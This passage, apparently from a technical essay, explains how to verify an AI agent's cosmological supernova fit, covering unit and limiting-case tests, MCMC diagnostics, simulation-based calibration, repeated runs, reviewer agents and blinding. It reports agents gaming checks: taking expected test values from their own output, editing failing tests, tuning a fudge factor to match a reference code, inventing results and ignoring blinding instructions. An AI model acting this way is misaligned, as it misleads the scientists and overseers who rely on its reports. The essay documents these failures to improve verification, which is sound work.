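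The remaining failures differed between models. On the one-dimensional particle problem, 93 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures were invalid code, mostly because the model put explanations around the program. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, 71 per cent of the failures on the same problem and 91 per cent on the hydrogen molecule were programs that ran and gave a wrong number. On the electron problem, most of its failures were timeouts. As models improved, the main difficulty therefore shifted from writing code that runs to getting the science right. It may also shift from one attempt to the next, but the study does not break down the failure counts by attempt.

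Showing a model the correct answer made no significant difference, but both setups used the reference to determine whether an attempt had failed and when to stop. The result therefore does not justify Baresi and colleagues' inference that developers without a reference solver could also get correct code after a few attempts. Without the reference, the first program that ran would have looked like a success, as it did in cmbagent's loop.

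GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the best current models probably have higher success rates. But if their code crashes less often, a larger share of their remaining mistakes will be silent, meaning that the code runs but gives a wrong result. Large studies of coding errors may miss these mistakes entirely. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 faulty programs but included only those that failed to compile or crashed, because judging whether an output is wrong requires knowing what the program should do.

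### Tests for the likelihood

A few small tests can find most of these mistakes before the fit, but only 2.8 per cent of the researchers' accounts in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) mentioned automated tests, and 1.2 per cent mentioned checking the mathematics by hand.

Chi-square must have no units, so a unit check catches the wrong form `r**2 / sigma`, which has units of magnitudes. A unit check cannot catch a wrong exponent on (1 + z) or a wrong logarithm base, because neither error changes the units.

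**Limiting cases.** The distance formula has simple solutions at both ends of the prior:

- For ΩΛ = 1, d_L = (c/H0) · z(1 + z).
- For ΩΛ = 0, d_L = (2c/H0) · [(1 + z) − √(1 + z)].

The program should reproduce both. The wrong exponent from the earlier example, (1 + z′)² instead of (1 + z′)³, passes the first test because the matter term is zero in that case, but it fails the second by 0.37 magnitudes at z = 1.

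A distance modulus computed by hand provides a check on the code. For z = 0.5 and ΩΛ = 0.7, the integrand is 1 at redshift 0, 0.882 at 0.25 and 0.764 at 0.5. Simpson's rule gives (0.5/6) · (1 + 4 × 0.882 + 0.764) = 0.441. With H0 = 70, the luminosity distance d_L is 2,833 megaparsecs and the distance modulus μ is 42.26. The program with the wrong exponent returns 42.37, and the difference of 0.11 is far too large to be rounding error.

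The noise model needs its own test. If every residual is 0.02 magnitudes, the covariance matrix from the calibration example gives a chi-square of 0.85, while a program that ignores the shared error gives 5.8.

The agent can check its code against established packages by comparing its distances with those of CAMB and its whole likelihood with an official one. CosmoFit, for instance, uses the official supernova likelihoods available through Cobaya, a package for cosmological fits. Such comparisons can reveal mistakes that test runs miss. *LQCDMaster* (2026), which describes an agent for quark simulations, reports that several of the agent's programs passed syntax checks and test runs but disagreed with expert-written code.

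In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026), automated general mathematical checks, such as convergence tests, reduced silent failures from 42 to 1.5 per cent across 134 cases. These checks test whether a program solves its equations accurately, but they can miss errors in the equations themselves, such as a missing term.

### Why an agent's own tests can share its mistake

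An agent can write hundreds of tests in minutes, but it also has to supply the expected answers. If it calculates them from a formula that mistakenly contains (1 + z′)², it will set the expected value at z = 0.5 to 42.37, and the faulty program will pass.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with five language models on three sets of Python exercises. They collected programs that ran but gave wrong answers, excluding those with the most obvious faults. The models then wrote tests, either in the same conversation after the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests written from the description alone.

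One method that had Claude Haiku 4.5 check its own tests produced more tests than working from the description alone (7,789 compared with 4,374) but detected fewer faults. Line coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, was above 90 per cent in nearly all conditions and did not explain the difference in detection either. The exercises were short and the models fairly small, so the percentages may not carry over to a cosmology code. Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, which suggests that separating the tests from the code is only part of the solution.

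*spectroxide* (2026) describes a program, mostly written by Claude Code, that calculates small distortions in the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background. One coefficient, for the radiation that electrons emit when they pass close to ions, was too small by a factor of about 10¹¹. The program still passed 375 tests because Claude had taken the expected values in the relevant tests from the program's own output. A physicist found the mistake by comparing the program's results with published work. A unit check would also have found it, since the coefficient should have been dimensionless but had units of volume.

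Checking the code against limiting cases, published results or established packages avoids this problem, because the expected values don't depend on the agent's assumptions. Anthropic recommends long unsupervised coding projects for tasks where such a reference exists, such as rewriting a numerical solver. The check works as long as the agent cannot change the expected values, but Claude sometimes edited failing tests to fit the code during the *spectroxide* project.

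An agent can also adjust its code to match a reference without getting the physics right. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how this produced the fudge factor in the 57-session project. The agent compared its code with CLASS-PT, an established program for galaxy clustering, and fixed 10 of 15 documented problems on its own. When two spectra still differed from CLASS-PT's by 1 to 2 per cent, it tried different values of an added factor until 0.27 brought all nine spectra within 1 per cent. Because the agent had tuned the factor to one set of cosmological parameters, the code would have given wrong predictions for others.

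Nguyen exposed the problem by setting the factor to zero and asking what it stood for. With the factor at zero, previously good spectra fell outside the 1 per cent limit. The correct formula needed three lines of code and no tuned factor. A reference test should therefore cover many parameter values, including some the agent has not seen. *CAMB v2* (2026) describes another safeguard. When a result misses its accuracy target, a separate agent must trace the failure to the responsible lines in a disposable copy of the code, so that a fix addresses the cause.

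References can also be wrong. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a widely used set of scientific coding problems, found 262 defects, 192 of which could make a correct solution fail. In 33 cases, the scientific reference answer was wrong. If an agent's code disagrees with a reference, the agent should find the reason before it changes either.

When no package covers the model, a second implementation can be the reference. A different agent, preferably one based on another model, writes it from the written specification without seeing the first program. A script then runs both programs at many points, including extreme ones, as *SciWalker* (2026) does to validate automatically generated coding problems. For the supernova fit, the script should compare log-likelihoods, not just the best-fit values. The log-likelihoods may differ if one program leaves out the 2π term, but the difference must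 be the same at every point.

This comparison cannot find a mistake in the specification. If 5 per cent of programs contain a mistake and half of those mistakes come from the specification, a second implementation leaves a mistake undetected in at least 2.5 per cent of programs. Two agents that read the same ambiguous tritium paper could leave out the same term, just as most of cmbagent's runs left out raw_cl. A parameter recovery test also misses these mistakes if the simulated data come from the same specification. The specification therefore needs its own check against the limiting cases, ideally before either agent starts coding.

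## Running the fit and reporting the constraints

Once the likelihood has passed its tests, the agent runs an MCMC program and turns the samples into a result. It rarely needs to write its own sampler, because established packages are reliable when given the right model. Most mistakes at this stage come from trusting converged chains too much or describing the result wrongly.

### Four chains from different starting points

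A single chain can look steady while it explores only part of the posterior. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends running at least four chains that start far apart. In the supernova fit, an agent could start them at ΩΛ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, with different values of H0. If all the chains start at the best fit, they can agree before they have explored the posterior.

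Samplers often use the early draws, or warm-up, to tune their step size. Once the agent has discarded them, the remaining draws should look the same in every chain, and the diagnostic R-hat measures whether they do. Suppose each chain has N draws, W is the average variance within a chain, and V is the variance of the chain means. Then

R̂ = √[(N − 1)/N + V/W]

If the chains agree, V is tiny and R-hat is close to 1. Programs usually cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so that a steady drift within a chain also raises R-hat.

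For many years the usual limit on R-hat was 1.1, which is lenient. For long chains, R-hat reaches 1.1 only when the chain means scatter by 0.46 posterior standard deviations. Vehtari and colleagues recommend 1.01, which corresponds to 0.14 standard deviations. They also found that the older R-hat misses chains with the same mean but different spreads. When one of four chains had a third of the variance of the others, R-hat stayed well below 1.1. Their version replaces the draws with their ranks, computes a second R-hat from the distances to the median, and reports the larger of the two.

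The agent also needs enough draws. Neighbouring draws in a chain resemble each other, so they contain less information than independent ones. The effective sample size is

ESS = S / (1 + 2 Σ ρₜ)

where S is the total number of draws and ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. If that correlation is 0.9 for neighbours and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the sum is 9 and 10,000 draws are worth only about 530. Xue, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ELISA*, saw a similar loss when they fitted the X-ray spectrum of the Crab Nebula. A traditional sampler kept 40,000 steps but produced no more than about 1,000 effective samples, while a sampler that follows the slope of the posterior produced about 10,000 from 20,000 draws.

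The sampling error of the posterior mean is the posterior width divided by √ESS. At the minimum ESS of 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend, this error is one twentieth of the width, or 0.001 for an ΩΛ with an uncertainty of 0.02. The ends of an interval are less accurate. For a Gaussian posterior with 400 effective samples, the 5 and 95 per cent limits are uncertain by about a tenth of the width, so the agent should also check the separate "tail" ESS.

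Xue and colleagues recommended the same two thresholds in October 2026. They add that an R-hat near 1 is "necessary but not sufficient".

### Converging on the wrong posterior

R-hat only compares chains with each other, so it cannot detect an error in the likelihood code that all four share. If the distance formula has the wrong exponent, for example, the chains agree on an ΩΛ near 0.5, and running them longer only makes the estimate of that wrong value more precise.

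In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) measured how often AI-written MCMC programs contain such mistakes. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for 16 statistical models from plain-language descriptions, five times each. All 80 programs went through more than twenty checks for common errors, including many that let a program run but give the wrong posterior. Only 43 passed, and 28 of those also passed a test run on simulated data. When the agent could use the results of these checks to revise its code, it produced a passing program within five attempts for each of 136 models.

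Zou and colleagues also used R-hat to test correctness. They ran one chain from the AI-written program and one from an established program on the same data, then computed R-hat for the pair. If the two programs sample different posteriors, R-hat rises. It was 1.01 or lower for 135 of the 136 models, although three of these had no established program for comparison. Even at an R-hat of 1.01, the two means can differ by about a quarter of the posterior width.

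Chains that fail to converge can also contain useful information. If the supernova model has both H0 and a free magnitude offset, many combinations of the two fit the data equally well, and the chains drift among them. Zou and colleagues note that automated checks cannot yet reliably distinguish this kind of degeneracy from a coding error. An agent that narrows the priors until the chains converge hides the degeneracy and reports a constraint on H0 that comes from the priors rather than the data. It should instead sample the combination of H0 and the offset that the data determine.

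### Parameter recovery

In a parameter recovery test, the simulated supernova table should have the real redshifts and error bars and go through the same reading, joining and fitting code as the real table.

One simulation is a weak test. If the true ΩΛ is 0.70 and the fit gives 0.74 ± 0.02, the code may still be correct, because a miss this large happens by chance in about one run in 20. A program with error bars 2.2 times too wide would report ±0.045, and the same miss would look like a success. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) make this argument with a small worked example in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. They mistake a variance for a standard deviation, so the miss in their example is 1.5 posterior widths, not more than two, but the argument is sound.

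A hundred simulations can reveal errors in both the value and the error bar. The average recovered ΩΛ is uncertain by 0.02/√100 = 0.002, so a bias of 0.006 stands out at three standard deviations. The ±1 standard deviation intervals should contain the true value in 68 simulations, give or take 5. If the joining step enters every supernova twice, the error bars are too narrow and only about 52 of the intervals contain the true value.

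Reports should state any disagreement between fits in posterior widths. *CosmoFit*, a program for fitting cosmological models, passed a recovery test, and its posterior means agreed with those of a separate Cobaya run to within one per cent. For an H0 of 73.5 ± 1.1, however, one per cent would be two thirds of the error bar.

### Simulation-based calibration

A recovery test at ΩΛ = 0.7 can miss a bug that matters only at other values. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) also points out that Bayesian intervals are guaranteed to have the right coverage only on average over the prior, and not at any single true value. Simulation-based calibration, or SBC, tests this average. For the supernova fit, the agent would follow the procedure of Talts and colleagues:

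1. Draw ΩΛ and H0 from their priors and simulate 580 distance moduli.
2. Fit the simulated data and thin the chain to 99 nearly independent draws.
3. Count how many of the 99 values of ΩΛ lie below the true one. This count is the rank, from 0 to 99.
4. Repeat the procedure 400 times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the code is correct, every rank is equally likely because, given the simulated data, the true value and the other 99 values are all random draws from the same posterior.

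The shape of the histogram helps identify a mistake. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, and a U shape means they are too narrow or the draws are still correlated. A slope means the posterior is biased, with too many high ranks if the fitted values are too low. With 20 bins, each should contain about 20 of the 400 ranks. If every supernova appears twice, the first and last bins contain about 49 each.

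Simulation-based calibration (SBC) needs hundreds of fits, but they can run in parallel. Talts and colleagues note that even a few simulations will catch gross errors.

The standard version can miss a fit that ignores the data. If a bug makes the likelihood constant, the fit returns the prior, so the true value and the 99 draws all come from the prior and the histogram is flat, as it would be for a correct fit. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) closed this gap by also ranking the log-likelihood. The true parameters usually fit their own simulated data far better than random draws from the prior do, so their log-likelihood almost always ranks near the top, which exposes the bug.

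SBC also runs many of its simulations at parameter values that the real data have already ruled out, such as ΩΛ = 0.1. In *Posterior SBC* (2025), Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues propose drawing the true values from the posterior instead of the prior, which tests the code in the region that matters for the data at hand.

Parameter recovery and simulation-based calibration (SBC) both test whether the simulator and the fitting program agree. If both programs use the same distance function with the wrong exponent, a fit to data simulated with ΩΛ = 0.7 still recovers 0.7, and the SBC ranks are still uniform. The simulator should therefore get its distances from another package, such as CAMB. Neither test detects a misread data file, because the simulated distances replace the real ones.

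### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. In Xue and colleagues' version, the software repeatedly draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a dataset with them, refits the model and records how poor the fit is. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets that fit at least as badly as the real one. A value near 0 means the real data fit worse than the model predicts, and a value near 1 means they fit suspiciously well.

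The check's usefulness depends on which quantity it compares. Chi-square is a poor choice for Union2.1 because Suzuki and colleagues had already adjusted the errors to give a good value. The average residual of each survey, or the trend of the residuals with direction on the sky, would reveal more. Another option is to predict each supernova from a fit to the other 579 and see whether the observed values are scattered as the predicted distributions imply.

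If the parameters fully absorb a mistake, no choice of quantity will reveal it. The table shows which checks would catch five mistakes in the supernova fit, assuming the error bars have not been adjusted to fit the model.

| Mistake | R-hat and ESS | Repeated recovery tests or SBC | Predictive check of chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + z′)² in the fitting code only | Missed | Caught | Missed |
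| (1 + z′)² in both the simulator and the fitting code | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Every supernova entered twice in the joining step | Missed | Caught if the simulated tables go through that step | Missed |
| Listed errors half the size of the real scatter | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Drift of 0.05 magnitudes per unit redshift in the data | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Checking the distance formula in its limiting cases would catch the shared exponent. Finding the drift takes outside information, such as a recalibration of the telescopes or a second set of supernovae.

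### Results that come from the prior

If the data barely constrain a parameter, its posterior mostly reflects the prior. A common sign is a posterior that piles up against one of the prior's limits, as in some of cmbagent's fits to galaxies and exoplanets. Xue and colleagues describe a typical cause in their model of the Crab's spectrum. They added a cutoff energy, which could drift far above the observed energies, where it has no effect on the fit to the data. The posterior mean then depends on where the analyst set the prior's upper limit.

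The width of the posterior is another clue. A flat prior of width w has a standard deviation of w/√12, which is 0.29 for an ΩΛ between 0 and 1. A posterior about as wide as this means that the data have added almost nothing. Ong and Handley (2025), in *unimpeded*, measure the difference between prior and posterior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = ∫ P(θ) ln[P(θ)/π(θ)] dθ

Here π is the prior and P the posterior. D is zero if the two are identical, and is roughly the logarithm of the factor by which the data have narrowed the range. An ΩΛ with an uncertainty of 0.02 has a D of about 2.5. cmbagent's H0, with an uncertainty of 0.34 and a prior from 50 to 90, has a D of about 3.4. But the narrowing for H0 came from a convention in the table, so a large D doesn't prove that a parameter has been measured.

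The most direct test is to change the prior and run the fit again. For a roughly Gaussian posterior with standard deviation σ, a gentle change in the shape of the prior moves the peak by about

δθ = σ² · d(ln π)/dθ

Suppose the agent replaces the flat prior on ΩΛ with one proportional to ΩΛ. At ΩΛ = 0.7, the slope of the log prior is 1/0.7. If the error bar σ is 0.02, the posterior peak moves by 0.0006, which is negligible. If σ were 0.2, the peak would move by about 0.06, or almost a third of the error bar. The agent should also widen the limits of each flat prior and report any parameter whose value changes noticeably.

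### Comparison with public chains

An agent can also compare its posterior with one that specialists have computed. In November 2025, Ong and Handley released a grid of chains for eight cosmological models, covering ten datasets and 31 pairs of datasets. With a few lines of Python, an agent can download the chains for one combination and the settings that produced them.

The grid uses the 1,048 Pantheon supernovae, not Union2.1. The agent should therefore run its code on Pantheon first, with the same likelihood and priors as the grid, and switch to Union2.1 once the posteriors agree. If the two sets of chains have 1,000 effective samples each, their means should typically differ by about 0.05 posterior widths. A difference of 0.2 widths would point to a real difference in the code, the data or the priors.

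Matching the priors takes some care. For example, the grid has flat priors on H0, from 20 to 100, and on the physical densities of ordinary and dark matter, which are proportional to the matter share times H0². Supernovae alone constrain only the matter share, to about 0.3. A given range of matter shares covers a wider range of physical densities when H0 is high, so the flat priors favour high values of H0. By this calculation, H0 should come out at about 79 ± 16, even though the data do not constrain it. This is narrower than the flat prior's 60 ± 23, so it could be mistaken for a weak measurement. Raising the upper limit on H0 to 120 would reveal the problem, because the estimate would rise too.

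Agreement with a reference chain cannot rule out a mistake that both analyses share, such as a calibration error in the published distances.

### Mistakes in the write-up

A report can be wrong even when the chains are correct. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numbers in 18 papers by research agents back to the agents' own files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist in the files, but they came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. In a supernova analysis, an agent could make the same mistake by taking ΩΛ from the final run and its error bar from the short timing test.

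Searching the files for each number does not solve this problem, since in the same study such a search accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the text around a number with the description of the result in the files. Human annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers to be traceable. But the program certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the others were traceable too, so failing the check is not evidence of an error. A simpler safeguard is to have a script insert every number into the report from the results file of a named run.

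People make these mistakes too. In their text, Ong and Handley attribute one plot to supernova distances and the Dark Energy Survey, but in the caption they name the Planck satellite and a different galaxy survey. They also report H0 = 73.2 ± 1.3 from an absolute magnitude that is uncertain by 0.049. That uncertainty alone contributes ±1.7 to H0, so the smaller error bar probably comes from an earlier publication. An agent could easily automate this kind of arithmetic check.

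The description of the method can be wrong even when every number is right. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 code repositories made by research agents and found 28 in which the code did not match the paper's claims. In eight repositories, rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers but did not support the description. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent's program earned a valid score but the paper presented a different algorithm. For example, the paper described a fast approximation to a simulator, while the code ran the full simulator every time. In a supernova analysis, the equivalent would be a report that describes a fit with a covariance matrix when the code treated the errors as independent.

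Finding such faults requires the code and logs as well as the text. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, an AI judge that saw only the transcript found 64 per cent of the failure patterns that human experts had marked. A judge that could open the files and run the code, and that also followed a more detailed rubric, found 81 per cent.

A report can also leave out how the agent arrived at its result. If an agent tries ten reasonable versions of a fit and reports the one closest to the published value, its error bar does not account for that selection. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, found that 16 reported how many attempts they made and how they selected the result, but only nine released their random seeds or execution traces.

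Agents can catch misreporting when they are told to check for it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two projects in which a lead agent was told to double-check its subagents' work. The subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the lead agent caught all five before the final draft. The agents also dropped some of their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to give a reliable rate.

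### The Atacama results

A report can also overstate results that are numerically correct. Xu and Borrett had to correct this in their May 2026 paper on a virtual laboratory of agents. The agents compared public maps of the cosmic microwave background from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope (ACT), made with different detectors and at different frequencies. Repeated maps from the same channel agreed to about one per cent, while maps at different frequencies differed by a few per cent. The agents concluded that no single range of angular scales suits every pair of maps.

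In the first version of the paper, Xu and Borrett wrote that the system "produces analysis-grade diagnostics" and presented "recommended scale cuts". One of the laboratory's own papers also advertised such recommendations in its title. A scale cut determines which angular scales cosmologists include in a fit, so these recommendations were in effect instructions to other scientists on how to use the telescope's data.

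In the revised version, Xu and Borrett call the results exploratory, ask readers to treat them with caution, and say that they are not recommendations for scale cuts. They thank "ACTors", presumably members of the ACT team, for pointing out the unfortunate framing of the first version, so the reason they give for the change is the framing, not a wrong number.

The criticism was fair, because agreement between maps is not enough to decide which scales are safe for measuring cosmological parameters. Two maps can agree at some scale because both contain the same foreground emission or calibration error, and they can disagree because of foreground differences that a good fit already accounts for. The agents had reanalysed maps that the ACT team had already tested and used, and the first version presented this exploration as an established result. Tracing every number to its file would not have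 revealed the problem.

### A model report of the supernova fit

A good report separates what the data determined from what the analyst assumed. In the example below, the values of ΩΛ come from Suzuki and colleagues, and the results of the checks are invented.

> The Union2.1 supernovae give ΩΛ = 0.705 ± 0.04 in a flat universe, including systematic errors, and 0.723 ± 0.02 with statistical errors only. This is a reanalysis of 580 published distances. It assumes dark energy of constant density and Gaussian errors, and relies on the publishers' calibration, quality cuts, host-mass correction and covariance matrix. The prior on ΩΛ is uniform between 0 and 1. H0 is fixed at 70, and a free magnitude offset has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. Doubling the range of the offset changed ΩΛ by less than 0.001. These data cannot determine H0, because the published distances use H0 = 70 by convention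 and the offset absorbs any other value. The fit therefore has no bearing on the disagreement between other measurements of H0. It also does not test whether the universe is flat. Four chains from separate starting points gave a largest R-hat of 1.003 and at least 2,000 effective samples in both the centre and the tails. In 100 simulations with distances from CAMB, the ±1 standard deviation interval contained the true ΩΛ 69 times. These checks cannot detect a calibration error in the published distances beyond the systematic errors already included. Chi-square is not an independent test here, because the publishers adjusted the errors to give a good fit. The agent ran the full fit three times. The first two runs crashed, and all the numbers above come from the third. The data files with their checksums, the code, the random seeds, the chains and the logs of all three runs accompany this report.

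## Repeated runs, reviewing agents and human approval

The checks described so far mostly happen within a single run, where the agent that made a mistake often also writes the test for it. Another run, another agent or a person can check the work from outside, but this helps only if the outside check doesn't repeat the original run's mistake.

### The same question almost 5,000 times

The simplest outside check is to run the analysis again, which Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did 4,946 times in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They built on a 2018 experiment in which 29 research teams received the same data on football referees and tested whether players with darker skin get more red cards. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

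Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the football data, data from a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys. The agents used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. For each question, the researchers fixed the quantity to estimate, so two agents could not disagree only because one reported an odds ratio and the other a difference in risk. The agents decided everything else, such as which rows to drop, which variables to adjust for and how to calculate the error bars.

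Four models ran the analyses, each with five versions of the prompt. One version was neutral, one told the agent to doubt the hypothesis, and one told it to expect the hypothesis to be true. The other two told it to search for the analysis that most strongly supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these added that the user did not care how it did so.

A separate agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then audited every run. It read the whole transcript, including the code and its output, and scored the work on 13 points. In pilot runs, some agents had invented all their results, and others had recalled the published findings on referees instead of analysing the data. The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67 per cent. The table shows the share it rejected.

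| Model | Neutral prompt | Search for support | Search at any cost | All five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 41% | 48% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 39% | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 33% | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 82% | 84% | 48% |

The results of the approved analyses still varied widely. In the election data, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. Compared with the sceptical prompt, the most extreme search prompt raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points in the election data and by 66 in the programming trial. The audit narrowed these gaps but did not close them. Telling the agent what to expect made much less difference than telling it to search. By analogy, mentioning to an agent that ΩΛ should be near 0.7 probably does little harm, but telling it to keep trying until it gets 0.7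 may well produce that value.

The auditor did not reliably notice when an agent mixed up the direction of an effect, for example by reporting support when its estimate pointed the other way. Such mix-ups occurred in just under 1 per cent of runs, and Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a script that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction. The auditor also ran on Sonnet, as did one of the four analysts, and it rejected Sonnet's neutral runs far less often than the others'. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have missed the kinds of error that Sonnet tends to make. The study cannot separate these explanations because it had no second auditor from another model family.

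### Differences of method, mistakes and selective reporting

When runs disagree, the analyst has to find out whether they differ in method or some of them are wrong. Two analysts of the supernova data might reasonably choose different rules for outliers and still defend them after hearing each other's reasons, whereas using (1 + z′)² in the distance formula is a mistake that both would accept once it was pointed out.

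If several defensible analyses scatter by 0.01 in ΩΛ and each has an error bar of 0.02, the analyst can include the scatter in the total uncertainty, which becomes √(0.02² + 0.01²), or 0.022. The analyst should exclude a run that contains a mistake. If four correct runs give 0.70 and a fifth gives 0.50 because it used the wrong exponent, including the fifth lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.66.

Some differences in method arise because the description of an analysis is incomplete. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving agents the written method of one of the 29 human teams and letting them fill in the gaps. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the gaps in that description mattered little. The reader of a supernova report can run the same test by giving its method section to several fresh agents. If their values of ΩΛ vary widely, the section omits something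 important.

The low cost of repeated runs also makes selective reporting easy. If a claim is false but 10 per cent of defensible analyses support it, the chance that at least one of 20 independent analyses supports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The same applies to measured values. If ten defensible fits scatter by 0.01, the highest lies on average about 0.015 above the centre. No single run contains a mistake, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell how the analyst chose it. Bertran and colleagues therefore want AI-generated analyses to come with the full range of results and the exact prompts. Choosing the main analysis and the number of runs in advance also helps.

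Agreement between runs is limited evidence that a result is correct, because repetition exposes only mistakes that vary from run to run, like those that spread cmbagent's galaxy masses over a factor of several hundred. It misses mistakes that the request, the data file or the model's tendencies produce every time, such as cmbagent's unfounded H0. If an ambiguous request gives each run an independent 80 per cent chance of making the same mistake, five runs will all agree on the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵) and on the right one 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2⁵), so a unanimous result is almost certainly wrong. Adding runs would not correct the mistake and would make the wrong answer look more precise.

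### A particle-physics system with built-in review

A reviewer can find a mistake that every run shares if it knows or tries something the analysing agent did not. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, put reviewers at every stage of a system called Just Furnish Context (JFC). JFC runs in Claude Code, and all of its agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in the main analyses.

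The researchers gave JFC short requests and public data from experiments at CERN, mainly ALEPH and CMS. ALEPH recorded collisions of electrons and positrons until 2000, and CMS is at the Large Hadron Collider. One request was to measure the signal strength of Higgs bosons that decay into tau particles. A signal strength of 1 means there are as many of these decays as the standard theory predicts.

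An orchestrating agent divides the work among new agents, which get information about earlier steps only from written files and a log. No phase can begin until the previous one has passed its review.

| Phase | Work | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | Survey two or three published analyses, plan the selection of events, list the uncertainties, decide what to hide | Four agents |
| 2. Exploration | Inspect the data and rank the variables | The working agent itself and a plot checker |
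| 3. Processing | Select events, estimate backgrounds, test the corrections | One reviewer and the plot checker |
| 4a. Expected result | Build the statistical model and fit simulated data | Five reviewers and an arbiter |
| 4b. Partial result | Fit 10 per cent of the real data | The same panel, then a person |
| 4c. Full result | Fit all the data | One reviewer and the plot checker |
| 5. Documentation | Produce the final report and figures | Six reviewers and the arbiter |

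The physics reviewer is the most unusual member of the panel. JFC gives it the original request and the document under review, but not the method instructions, the list of conventions or any earlier reviews, because Moreno and colleagues wanted it to judge the work as an outside referee would. This could help in a case like cmbagent's supernova fit, where the plan told the agent to compare its H0 with other measurements. A reviewer with the plan can confirm that the agent made the comparison, but one without it is freer to ask why a supernova fit should produce an H0 at all. The request also named H0, however, so it might still mislead the reviewer.

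A second agent, the critical reviewer, goes through all the instructions row by row, compares the analysis with published ones, and looks for results that have worsened since an earlier phase. A constructive reviewer suggests improvements, and other agents check the references and the typesetting.

The plot checker does not rely on looking at pictures. It tests the figures and the numbers behind them with code, and certain values raise a red flag:

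- a negative number of events, or an efficiency below 0 or above 1;
- a prediction with no uncertainty;
- a fit that has not converged;
- a chi-square per degree of freedom above 5;
- a nuisance parameter more than three standard deviations from its expected value.

The arbiter weighs the reviewers' objections and decides whether the phase passes, goes back for revision or needs a person to review it. It may overrule a reviewer but may not downgrade a red flag, which stops a model from explaining away an impossible number. However, the limits that trigger red flags are loose. For a fit to 580 supernovae, a chi-square per degree of freedom of 1.3 would already be five standard deviations too high. Using the wrong exponent in the distance formula would not raise any of these flags.

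JFC also requires signal injection, in which the agent adds an artificial signal of known size to simulated data and checks whether the fit recovers it. This is the particle physics version of a parameter recovery test, and it fails to detect the same mistakes.

### Blinding and the decision to look

An analyst who can see the result tends to keep searching for mistakes until it looks right. The final value then drifts towards what the analyst expected, even if every correction was valid. Blinding removes this influence by hiding the result until the method is fixed.

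In JFC, the agents may not look at the signal region, the part of the data that contains the signal, until they have permission. They develop the analysis on simulated data and then fit a random 10 per cent of the real data. After the review of that fit, the system stops and gives a person a draft report, the partial result and a seven-point checklist. The person can approve the full fit, ask for changes or end the analysis.

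The partial fit is a coarse test by design. With a tenth of the data, the statistical error is √10, or about 3.2, times as large. Because the partial sample is also part of the full one, the difference between the two results has a variance of

10σ² − σ² = 9σ²

where σ is the error of the full fit. The two results should therefore typically differ by 3σ. In a supernova fit with σ = 0.02, the partial fit would use 58 supernovae and miss the full result by about 0.06. It would reveal a crash or a gross disagreement with the model, but it could not reveal a bias of 0.03. For the same reason, it gives away little about the final answer.

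JFC's blinding has two gaps. The ban on looking at the signal region is only an instruction, and Moreno and colleagues themselves observe that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. The agents must also read earlier analyses in the first phase, so they can see the published answer even while the data are hidden.

For the supernova fit, a person could close both gaps by altering the data. A script that the agent cannot read draws a secret number δ and adds

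μ(z; 0.7 + δ) − μ(z; 0.7)

to every distance modulus, with H0 held constant. If δ is 0.06, a supernova at z = 0.5 becomes 0.05 magnitudes fainter. The alteration has almost exactly the shape of a change in ΩΛ, so the fit absorbs it. The agent can run all its checks, and chi-square hardly changes, but the fitted ΩΛ is too high by about δ. Once the method is fixed, the person runs the same code on the original table.

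This form of blinding also exposes an agent that copies the published result or reconstructs the table from memory. Such an agent would report an ΩΛ near 0.72, but a fit to the altered data would give about 0.78. The method works only if the agent cannot download the original table, so the person has to block its internet access during this stage.

### The errors that got through

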